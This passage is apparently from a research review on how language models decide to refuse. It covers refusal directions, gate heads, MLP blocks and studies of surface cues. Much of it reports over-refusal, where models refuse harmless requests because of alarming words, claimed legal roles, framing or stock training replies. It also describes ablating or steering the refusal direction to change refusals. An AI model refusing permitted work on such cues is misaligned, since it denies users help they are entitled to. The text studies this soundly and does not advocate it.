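If an alarming word were enough to make Haiku refuse, amplifying its representation of that word should have caused a refusal, but it didn't. Refusal depended on how the word related to the request. This result comes from one prompt in one model, but it is some of the best evidence that the computation upstream of the refusal direction does more than detect words.

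Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) have since found an interaction that involves the user's stated purpose. In *Circuits Updates*, they report that Haiku answered a set of 129 two-choice questions without error, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. Yet in roughly 93% of cases, a feature that marks the correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. So Haiku usually represented the right answer but often withheld it.

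The researchers traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when Haiku detects harm and offers an alternative. Inside some attention heads, it combines with harm-detection features to reduce the attention paid to the correct answer. This is a true interaction, because an attention score multiplies information from one position by information from another. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening the harm feature they had identified did not consistently restore accuracy, and they suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the "refuse and redirect" feature it feeds.

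This interaction affects what Haiku does once it has detected harm, and the detection itself may not work the same way. A stated wish to hurt someone is also an obvious cue. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### How well a list of features predicts refusal

If refusal follows a simple rule, a short list of features with fixed weights should predict it well. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, fitted such a rule to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose 75 features whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, gave each a weight, and used the weighted sum to predict how likely the model was to begin its reply with "I can't". They picked the cut-off that best separated refusals from answers.

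| Test prompts | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The simple rule performs poorly, especially in the first row, where it barely beats guessing. One cause is that each feature has a fixed weight, which does not change with context. For example, one feature responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to the harmless task of extracting subject lines from emails, and its single weight counted towards answering in both cases.

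Some of the other odd weights matched how the model behaved. A feature for describing religious and ethnic groups also counted towards answering, because Llama often answered requests for such descriptions. Llama refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with 42.9% of prompts overall.

This is not enough evidence to conclude that Llama itself weighs cues in context. The conspiracy feature mixes two unrelated subjects, which may reflect a fault in the SAE rather than how the model decides. The rule also used only 75 of the 12,288 available features, all from one layer. The researchers selected them for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not for predicting which harmful prompts the model will refuse. A longer list with fixed weights might do much better. Habibi and colleagues treat the rule as a rough guide to how features relate to refusal, not as the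 model's full decision boundary.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked directly for interactions between features in the same two models that Yeo and colleagues had studied. They trained a factorization machine, a statistical model that includes a weight for each feature and a term for every pair. In Llama, the features it selected were much more important for refusal than those selected by an ordinary linear probe. They concluded that the features interact in a fundamentally non-linear way.

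The comparison gives the factorization machine an advantage, however. The researchers used it to find features that resembled ones they already knew to be important, but they ranked the probe's features only by weight. The factorization machine may have done better because of this prior knowledge, even if the interactions contributed little. A fairer test would compare how accurately the two methods predict refusals on new prompts.

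The same study found signs of backup features. Some features that were inactive during a normal refusal became active when the researchers suppressed others, and then helped preserve the refusal. A list of the features active on a prompt can therefore miss some that matter to refusal.

Backup features, like extra word lists, do not make a decision richer, and some of them are doubtful. In Llama, 74% of the supposed backups became active on the template's special tokens, and nearly all of those were active on the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request, and a chat model's activations at one position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the features there must have been responding to the researchers' intervention, not to the request. Yeo and colleagues left this token out of their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. The evidence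 for backups is stronger in Gemma, where they became active on a wider range of tokens.

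## How detected harm is turned into a refusal

Only attention heads move information between token positions. When the model processes a request, some of these heads must therefore carry the results to the template tokens, where the reply begins.

Arditi and colleagues looked for these heads in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their study. They projected each head's output at the last token onto the refusal direction to get its share of the total projection, as in the toy example. They took the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests and checked which tokens they attended to. Normally, the heads attended mainly to the user's instruction.

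This shows where the signal comes from, but not what information the heads read there. Suppose someone asks how to treat a dog that ate poison. A head that attends to "poison" may respond to that word alone. But by the middle layers, the vector at "poison" can also include information from earlier words, such as that the user wants to treat a dog, so a head can attend to one word and still pass on the result of a longer computation.

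The projection also measures only direct contributions. If an earlier head triggered the other eight but wrote little along the refusal direction, it would not be on the list.

### Detecting a topic does not settle the response

We need evidence that turning detection into refusal is a separate step before we ask which heads do it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found such evidence in political censorship, which is a convenient test case because the sensitive topics are well known and models handle them very differently.

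He trained linear probes to separate 24 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from 24 matched controls. The probes matched every label, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a linear probe with 4,096 numbers per activation can fit any labelling of 48 examples. A fairer test was to train the probe on five topics and test it on a sixth, since a probe that had only memorised its examples would fail.

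Accuracy on the held-out topics was high in four models whose answers had little in common. People classified 32 Chinese-language replies from each model, and one reply could fall into several categories:

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
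| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

The response can also vary within one model. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused 3 of the 16 questions in Chinese.

Frank uses "routing" for whatever links a detected topic to a type of response. He infers it from behaviour and interventions, and warns that his three stages of detection, routing and output are a descriptive framework, not a circuit he has observed. The probe results do not show whether the four models use the topic information equally, because a model may represent a topic clearly without using that representation when it replies.

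### Four ways to look for the route

In a second study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for the components that do the routing. His main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. He used 120 pairs of questions matched in structure, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall.

The first method, output attribution, estimates how much each head directly shifts the next word towards typical refusal words and away from the start of an ordinary answer. It is biased towards heads in late layers, whose output affects the choice of word almost directly. Like the projection in Qwen 1.8B, it can miss a head that acts through other heads.

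The second intervention, the directional one, weakens the sensitivity signal inside one head. To measure the effect on what the model is likely to write, Frank had it write a short answer to the control question, then calculated the average negative log probability per token of that same text after the sensitive question. We can call this number the surprise. It is normally higher after the sensitive question than after the control question, so an intervention that narrows the gap has made the model treat the two questions more alike.

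Activation interchange uses the same measure but swaps a head's entire activity between the two questions:

necessity = (fall in surprise when the head gets its control activity during the sensitive question) / gap

sufficiency = (rise in surprise when the head gets its sensitive activity during the control question) / gap

Suppose, for illustration, that the surprise is 3.00 after the sensitive question and 1.00 after the control, a gap of 2.00. If the first swap lowers 3.00 to 2.90, the head's necessity is 0.10/2.00, or 5%. If the second raises 1.00 to 1.04, its sufficiency is 0.04/2.00, or 2%. A head that scores on both measures may be a gate head, which starts the refusal signal. A head with some necessity but little sufficiency is more likely to be an amplifier head, which strengthens an existing signal.

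Finally, a knockout deletes one head's output and repeats the output attribution for later heads. If those heads then contribute less to refusal, they depended on the deleted head.

### A gate head in Qwen3-8B

The sensitivity signal in Qwen3-8B forms at layers 15 and 16, and Frank identified a gate head at layer 17. Frank would have missed this head using output attribution alone, because it ranked 292nd of the 1,152 heads and contributed less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal. In the directional test, on an initial 24 pairs, it ranked sixth and closed 1.8% of the gap, while the top-ranked head, at layer 22, closed 8.8%.

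The gate head stood out only in the interchange test, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the results for individual pairs 10,000 times, and none of these attempts matched the head's combined score.

Knocking out the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested. The sixth pushed harder towards refusal, which offset about 30% of the combined fall in the other five. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate weakened later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The most influential random head reached 7.7%, so the gate's effect is unusually large, but it is not the only head with a substantial effect.

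The heads' attention patterns are also consistent with these roles. The gate attended mostly to the sensitive term in sensitive questions, but to punctuation in controls with the same syntax. The amplifiers attended mostly to formatting and position tokens, which suggests that they strengthen a signal already in the residual stream rather than taking more information from the request.

The word "gate" calls for caution because Frank ran the interchange test on only the ten heads that ranked highest in the directional test. This head is the best candidate among those ten, and another head may start the process earlier.

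The other reason is that a head could score on both necessity and sufficiency merely by carrying the name of the event in the question, even in a model that never refused anything. An answer about the Berlin Wall is improbable after a question about Tiananmen Square partly because it is about the wrong event. This problem matters because Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions. The knockout result is less affected, since it is based on the push towards refusal words.

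The same order of events appeared in two smaller models, though at different places in the network:

| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Frank screened nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters, but he ran no knockouts on them, so he treats the heads he found there only as candidates. He compared four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. In every pair, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model, with drops ranging from about a quarter to more than fiftyfold. Larger models may spread the job over more heads. If so, results from small models exaggerate how much one head matters.

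### Testing the link between detection and refusal

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested a similar route in six models, using groups of heads instead of a single head. They wrote 51 pairs of nearly identical requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model. They called a head a detection head if it shifted its attention to the changed word, and a refusal head if its output pointed along the refusal direction while the model wrote its reply.

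The researchers then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two requests and measured the effect on the refusal heads. Putting the neutral output into the harmful request lowered the refusal heads' contribution by 19.5% to 34.6% of the normal gap in five of the six models. Putting the harmful output into the neutral request raised it by 39.4% to 70.6% of the gap. Everything before the swap stayed the same, so an earlier cause acting separately on both groups of heads can't explain these changes.

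These effects are far larger than those of Frank's single gate, although the measures differ. Adding the detection signal had more effect than removing it. This could mean that several inputs contribute to the same signal, as with refusal directions.

Llama 3 was the exception, at 0.7% and 18.2%. Its refusal heads also differed less between harmful and neutral requests to begin with. Chu and colleagues suggest that the route to refusal in this model is more diffuse or partly bypasses these detection heads.

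The method was bound to favour heads that focus on single words. A small change of wording determined whether the request in each pair was harmful, and the researchers chose detection heads because they attended to that change. They would have found such heads even in a model that also evaluated the rest of the request thoroughly.

### One head or many

Changes inside a model do not always alter what it writes, so Frank also tested how Phi-4-mini replied to harmful requests when he altered different groups of its heads. Two people labelled 198 replies as refusals or not, without knowing which heads he had altered. They agreed on 194, and a third person settled the other four.

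| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in one later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

With the gate altered, the model still refused 32 times out of 33, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This is evidence against the gate being a switch, since altering a switch should have stopped the refusals. The results for groups within one layer were also inconclusive. Only the two groups that spanned several layers had a clear effect. On the 15 requests that appeared in both the unaltered and ten-head conditions, 11 replies changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

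So control over refusal in Phi-4-mini is distributed across heads, even though one head measurably influences later ones. The number of heads altered does not explain the result alone, because altering 26 had no more effect than altering ten. But none of the conditions altered ten randomly chosen heads, and the labels recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the fall in refusals could come from general disruption of the model.

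Gemma-2-2B is a reason not to read too much into internal measurements. Its gate had the highest necessity of the three, but altering all the groups of heads that Frank singled out reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

Reblitz-Richardson measured which heads wrote the refusal signal in OLMo-3 and found that the contribution was similarly spread across many heads. The top head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten simply copied the harm signal from the request.

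### The part played by MLP blocks

An account based only on attention heads would also leave out much of the computation. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks supplied about 23% of the direct attribution on the varied set of questions and about 61% on questions about a single topic. In a separate test that measured the sensitivity signal, swapping the activity of the most influential MLP layers had more than twice the effect of swapping the activity of the gate. In OLMo-3, MLP blocks wrote 38% of the refusal signal.

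Chu and colleagues found that individual MLP neurons act between detection and refusal. Deleting the neurons that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction reduced the refusal heads' contribution more than deleting the detection heads did. MLP blocks cannot retrieve information from the request, so these neurons must be transforming information that attention heads have already delivered.

How sparse the route looks depends on what counts as one component. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, treated each layer's attention and each layer's MLP block as one component. In four models, ablating the refusal direction from the outputs of selected components, 28% to 48% of those upstream of the usual intervention point, reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. Attention supplied most of the difference between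 harmful and harmless requests, and the MLP contributions were more spread out.

The remaining components had almost no effect in two of the models but a noticeable effect in the other two, which suggests some duplication. The route also includes more than a quarter of the available components, so it is much less sparse than a single gate head would suggest.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) emphasizes MLP layers instead. The researchers transplanted parameters in two model families and found that the refusal behaviour they could transfer this way came mostly from MLP layers near the middle of the network. They note that this shows where a model stores the relevant information, not how it computes a refusal. Both findings can be true if MLP layers store much of what a model has learned about which requests to refuse, and attention heads bring the relevant parts of a request to the position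 where the reply begins.

### The effects of framing and topic

A small test by Frank suggests that the model has already interpreted some of the context by the time the gate acts. Frank gave Qwen3-8B 17 prompts that used the same keywords in different framings. The sensitivity score at layer 16, just before the gate, changed with the framing, which would not happen if the gate responded to a list of forbidden words. In some borderline cases, the score alone did not predict how the model would respond. Frank calls the test exploratory.

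The model's normal behaviour looks cruder. It refused all eight questions about Tiananmen Square and one of eight about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. It refused none about the other 13 topics, instead giving factual, evasive or slanted answers.

Frank then added the sensitivity direction to the matched control questions. At the strongest setting, the model refused six of the eight questions matched to internal party politics, six of those matched to Xinjiang, and four of those matched to China's internet censorship. It never refused the questions matched to Hong Kong or Falun Gong, and gave slanted answers instead.

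These results could mean that each topic has its own threshold for refusal, or that all topics share one threshold and the questions started at different distances below it. To tell the two apart, we would need to compare the total strength of the signal at the point where the model starts to refuse each question. There were only eight questions per topic, and the automated judges tended to undercount refusals.

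Models also differ in whether they refuse a sensitive topic altogether or only certain wordings. In his companion study, Frank reports that Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative wordings, such as a statement that Xi Jinping is a dictator. Refusing a topic regardless of phrasing is close to a reflex. Phi-4's refusals take at least one more thing into account, though a few hostile words might be enough to trigger them.

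### A simple rule or a short link

A sparse route could mean that the decision is simple, with a few heads applying a rule such as "if the request contains a flagged term, refuse". The route could also be a short link between two larger computations, one that assesses the request and one that writes the reply. In that case, the route could be sparse even if both computations were complex.

The evidence favours the view that the gate in Qwen3-8B is a link between the assessment of harm and the refusal, rather than a place where a decision is made by rule. The gate acts after a context-sensitive signal has formed, accounts for about 1% of the difference it is supposed to explain, and depends on many later components to have any effect. A link can still restrict the decision if it transmits little of the assessment.

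Reblitz-Richardson measured how much gets through. He took the part of each model's activations that represents moral content and copied progressively more of it between matched requests. He then recorded how much of the full effect this reproduced, both on the model's refusal signal and on its judgement of right and wrong. These are the results for OLMo-3:

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on the refusal signal |
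|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Judgement kept drawing on more of the moral content as directions were added, but refusal drew on no more of it after the third. In Llama-3.1, however, the corresponding figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so refusal there draws on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. The breadth of the short link between detected harm and refusal evidently varies between models.

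The OLMo-3 comparison used 42 pairs, and the study's test of the gap between judgement and refusal could not rule out a difference of zero. About three-quarters of the change in OLMo-3's refusal signal came from something other than moral content. That share might include relevant facts about the request, or consist of wording that happens to go with harmful requests.

Different harms may also share one route to refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) identified the 20% of MLP output channels in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for refusal in each of five harm categories. For any two categories, an average of 57% of the channels on either list were on both, compared with about 11% expected for random lists of that size. Five separate mechanisms would not overlap this much. The overlap could come from a general rule or from five different assessments that feed a common link. Channels that help to word any refusal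 would also add to it, because they would appear on every list.

Most of these experiments compare prompts that differ in the sensitive term, such as Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall, or a bomb and a model. A head whose activity differs between two such prompts may be passing on an assessment of the request or just the presence of the term. A better test would swap the gate's activity between a question about killing a neighbour and one about killing a Python process. If the swap changed the refusal signal, the gate must receive more than the word "kill".

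## Evidence that refusal follows surface cues

A defender of the reflex reading can accept that models represent harm in detail and that several kinds of harm contribute to the refusal signal. A model may contain the information that a request is harmless and still refuse, because its refusal depends on something cruder. Similarly, a receptionist at a clinic with detailed medical records may turn away anyone who coughs without checking those records.

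Some evidence from models' internals suggests that refusal follows surface cues. Llama 2's harm score was low for the harmless requests it refused, and OLMo-3's refusal signal drew on little of its moral content. In behavioural tests, researchers change one cue in a request, keep the relevant facts the same, and see whether the response changes.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

XSTest includes 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. Older chat models refused many of them, but current models refuse few. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on these questions for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of requests in FalseReject, another set of harmless requests that look harmful.

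These models do better than a filter for single words, which would refuse most of XSTest. But XSTest has been public for years, and developers may have trained on similar questions. The higher refusal rates on FalseReject would make sense if the models had learned exceptions for familiar phrases without learning to judge unfamiliar ones.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words on refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced an influential word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

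The researchers chose words that had a large effect on the refusal signal, so a typical word would matter less. They also used language models, not people, to check that the synonyms preserved the meaning. Even so, if refusal depended only on what a request asks for, swapping in synonyms should have made no difference.

Adding an unrelated word to the end of a harmless request can also make Qwen3.5-4B refuse it. In a test on requests that the model almost never refused, the ten words with the strongest effect on the refusal signal raised the refusal rate by 37 points compared with neutral words. Such words were mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes.

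In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so the refusals may not be a reflex, although they look like one. A reader might reasonably suspect that a user who ends a request for a cake recipe with a slur wants something offensive. The synonym test is better evidence of sensitivity to wording because the request keeps its meaning.

Other results in the study suggest that words do not have fixed weights, as they would in System A, the imaginary word filter. The researchers added 71,583 different words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and to harmless requests that it nearly always answered, then ranked the words by their effect on the refusal signal in each set. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words when added to requests the model tended to refuse, but above only 70% when added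 to the others.

However, a word's average effect on the requests that the model nearly always answered was quite predictable from the vector that the model assigns to the word before processing any context (the correlation was 0.78). So the surrounding request changes how much a word matters, but some words push the model toward refusal in almost any setting. Sixty of them were in the top 1% for all eight models.

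The effect also arises late in the computation. At the position of the added word, the difference between an alarming word and a neutral one barely predicted refusal, but just before the reply it predicted refusal much better. MLP blocks in late layers contributed 73% of the change, while attention from the end of the prompt directly to the word contributed 1%. The model therefore does further processing after the alarming word before the refusal signal is complete. That processing could be anything from looking up the word's usual effect to interpreting the whole request.

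### When a stated reason backfires

Stating a legitimate purpose can make a model more likely to refuse, though it should do the reverse if refusal depended on good reasons. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, added statements such as "I'm a defense lawyer" to harmless requests about violence, sex, crime and similar subjects. In three of the four small open models tested, the statements raised refusal rates by a factor of 2 to 20. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which refused only 21 of 1,000 requests to begin with.

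They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table shows the percentage that each model refused, before and after they added a statement that the user worked for a national supreme court:

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
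| Apertus 8B | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

The differences between languages are hard to explain except by wording. The statement raised Llama's refusal rate by 50 points in English but only 3 in German, although the facts and the user's role are the same in both. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing in any language, so this is a weakness of particular models.

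Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found a similar pattern in 2,390 real requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The three models they tested refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

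One explanation they suggest is that people often invent permission to get around safeguards, and that models have learned to distrust such claims. If so, the models are responding to something relevant, though crudely, since some people who claim permission do have it.

The models also refused 30.5% of requests that contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But Campbell and colleagues doubt that the models simply match keywords. They trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a request's text, scored 0.827, while one that used only the security terms and mentions of authorisation scored 0.572.

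That comparison is weaker than it looks. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about one request in twenty contained a listed term, and a cue that rare can't predict most refusals, however strong its effect. Embeddings also contain information about individual words, so a longer word list might have predicted refusals much better.

### Order, framing and separate filters

Refusal can also depend on details that have nothing to do with harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure option. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

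However, these refusals included no explanation and may have come from a separate safety filter. Two related models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, refused none of the choices. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, four Claude models produced 3,696 refusals, 99.4% of which came with a notice about restricted cyber content. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* also attributes most of Opus 5's over-refusal on one benchmark to a classifier, a separate program that screens requests.

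Such results may show that a commercial product reacts to surface cues, but they provide little evidence about the model's own refusal direction. The experiments with added words and legal roles avoid this problem because the researchers could run open models without an outside filter.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested biology research prompts under five framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of them under four framings and 86.7% under the fifth. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 94% under all five, and under the standard framing it refused 55 of 60 attempts at harmless prompts. Nova Pro's result shows that framing can strongly affect refusal, but a framing may add relevant information as well as change the wording. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that the required answer format also affected refusal in two models with about 8 billion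 parameters, though the internal evidence was weaker in one of them.

How much wording affects refusal depends on the subject of the task. In tests of older models, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that paraphrasing the instructions changed how often models wrongly refused to judge whether a text was offensive, but made little or no difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. This fits the idea that wording matters most when a request is already close to the boundary between compliance and refusal.

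### How training creates false triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested how harmless cues in harmful training examples lead to over-refusal. One training request was about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. The paper removed the harmful part, leaving a request about how to open a filing cabinet legally and retrieve documents, then rephrased it in stages until it was only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

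The requests were harmless versions of harmful ones. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model with its safeguards removed refused 4% of them. After safety training that included some ordinary instructions, it refused 71% of those closest to the harmful originals and 45% of those furthest away. Similarity in wording and subject made a large difference to how often the model refused.

The side effects could extend even to school mathematics. After training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the same model refused 96% of a set of maths problems. When the researchers instead used 248 harmless requests based on the false triggers, it refused only 1%, though it failed to refuse 3% of one set of harmful requests, up from none. A few hundred well-chosen examples can evidently teach a model that a cue alone doesn't justify a refusal.

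Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the replies in the training data instead of the requests. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In some versions, the replies to harmful requests began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help", followed by an explanation. In others, the replies contained only the explanation. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

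| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered, with no change on AdvBench. But compliance with another set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. Putting a few examples without the stock refusal in the prompt gave the same advantage without further training.

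The apology is only part of the problem, because the model still answered only 44% of the XSTest questions when every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!" A fixed opening may encourage a shortcut, because the model can predict those words as soon as it detects an alarming cue. The model has to process more of the request to predict an opening that gives a reason.

Kim and Kim also trained versions in which the stock refusal appeared only when a request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. For "kill", the share fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three questions out of 50. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each of the versions trained with a different word. The experiment supports a link between stock refusals and particular words, but the link is stronger for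 some words than for others.

The researchers did not measure a refusal direction in these models. But models trained on the same harmful requests relied on surface cues to different degrees, depending on how the training replies were written. How reflexively a model refuses may therefore reflect its training more than whether a single direction controls its refusals.

### Whether the direction tracks register

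A 2026 forum post argues that the refusal direction responds mainly to register, the style and grammatical form of a text, and hardly at all to danger. Each of the experiment's 20 groups of sentences contained a command and a statement about something harmful, and a command and a statement about something neutral. One command, for example, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb and another for a tutorial on making a candle. In all nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for far more of the variation along the direction than whether its subject was harmful or neutral. The neutral sentence scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of comparisons.

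The controls don't support such a broad conclusion. The direction came from pairs of reply openings such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from harmful and harmless requests, and the experiment did not test whether adding or removing it changed refusals. The direction could represent a conversational style that has little to do with how models decide to refuse. It also gave similar rankings in base models, which rarely refuse.

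The comparison between commands and statements is also unequal, because changing a command into a statement alters the whole sentence, while changing "bomb" to "candle" alters little more than one word. The experiment averaged activations over all the tokens, which dilutes the effect of a single word. A statement that bombs are explosive gives the model nothing to refuse, so a sensible refusal signal should be weaker for it than for a request.

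As a further control, the author computed a direction from pairs of harmful and neutral commands, so that both had the same register. This direction still responded mostly to register. But the author used PCA, which normally subtracts the average before finding the axis with the most variation. Suppose that the differences between harmful and neutral activations in four pairs are (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 2) and (4, −2). Subtracting the average, (4, 0), removes the 4 that the harmful commands have in common. The remaining variation is all in the second number, which reflects only how the pairs differ from one another. Difference-in-means would have kept the 4.

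The difference between commands and statements also cannot explain the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because their harmful and harmless examples were all instructions. Ablating that direction barely changed the models' scores on general tests, which would be surprising if the ablation had removed their ability to recognise a command.

The risk is real when the harmful and harmless examples differ in style, because the direction then partly reflects style. Changing the style of a new request will change its projection onto the direction, even if the model doesn't use that part of the direction to decide whether to refuse. The direction would then seem to depend more on surface cues than the model's decision does.

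### Whether knowledge of harm goes unused

The most important objection to the output-channel reading is that a detailed assessment of the request could exist earlier in the model without affecting refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that refusal followed actual harm much more than trigger words, but the model still refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, even though their harm scores were low.

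This pattern does not require the model to ignore harm. Suppose that a model gives a request a harm estimate of 0 or 1 and an alarm score of 0 or 1 for its wording, then calculates

s = 0.6 × harm + 0.5 × alarm

and refuses if s is above 0.4.

| Request | Harm | Alarm | s | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Refuses |
| Harmful, plain words | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Refuses |
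| Harmless, alarming words | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Harmless, plain words | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

This model does use its harm estimate, which is enough on its own to make it refuse a plainly worded harmful request. But a low estimate can't cancel the effect of alarming words. The reflex reading is therefore most plausible as the claim that the model uses signs of danger as reasons to refuse but makes too little use of signs of safety.

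*AOR-Bench* (2026) describes a related problem, over-refusal in models that take audio as input. It attributes this largely to models making too little use of background information that would show a request is harmless. We can't tell from wrong refusals alone whether a model failed to use this information or never extracted it, so internal measurements matter here.

There is also evidence that refusal depends on what a user wants done. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. The topic alone therefore did not cause these refusals, although a model might still treat a verb such as "explain" as a cue that a request is safe.

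A surface cue can interfere with a decision that also uses the right information, and this happens in people too. When someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, the word slows them down and sometimes makes them give the wrong answer, even though they can see the green and their answers normally depend on the ink.

### What a test of reasons would need

Over-refusal benchmarks deliberately collect difficult cases, so their error rates don't describe ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, and those refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In July 2026, Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. All of these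 results come from Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

A low rate of wrong refusals on ordinary requests is not evidence of careful judgement either. If one harmless request in a thousand contained a word on System A's list, System A would wrongly refuse only 0.1% of harmless requests, but it would still refuse every question about killing a Python process.

Most studies of over-refusal change the wording of a request but not the facts. They can show that an irrelevant cue affects refusal, but not that relevant facts have no effect. To test that, researchers must also change a decisive fact while keeping the cues the same.

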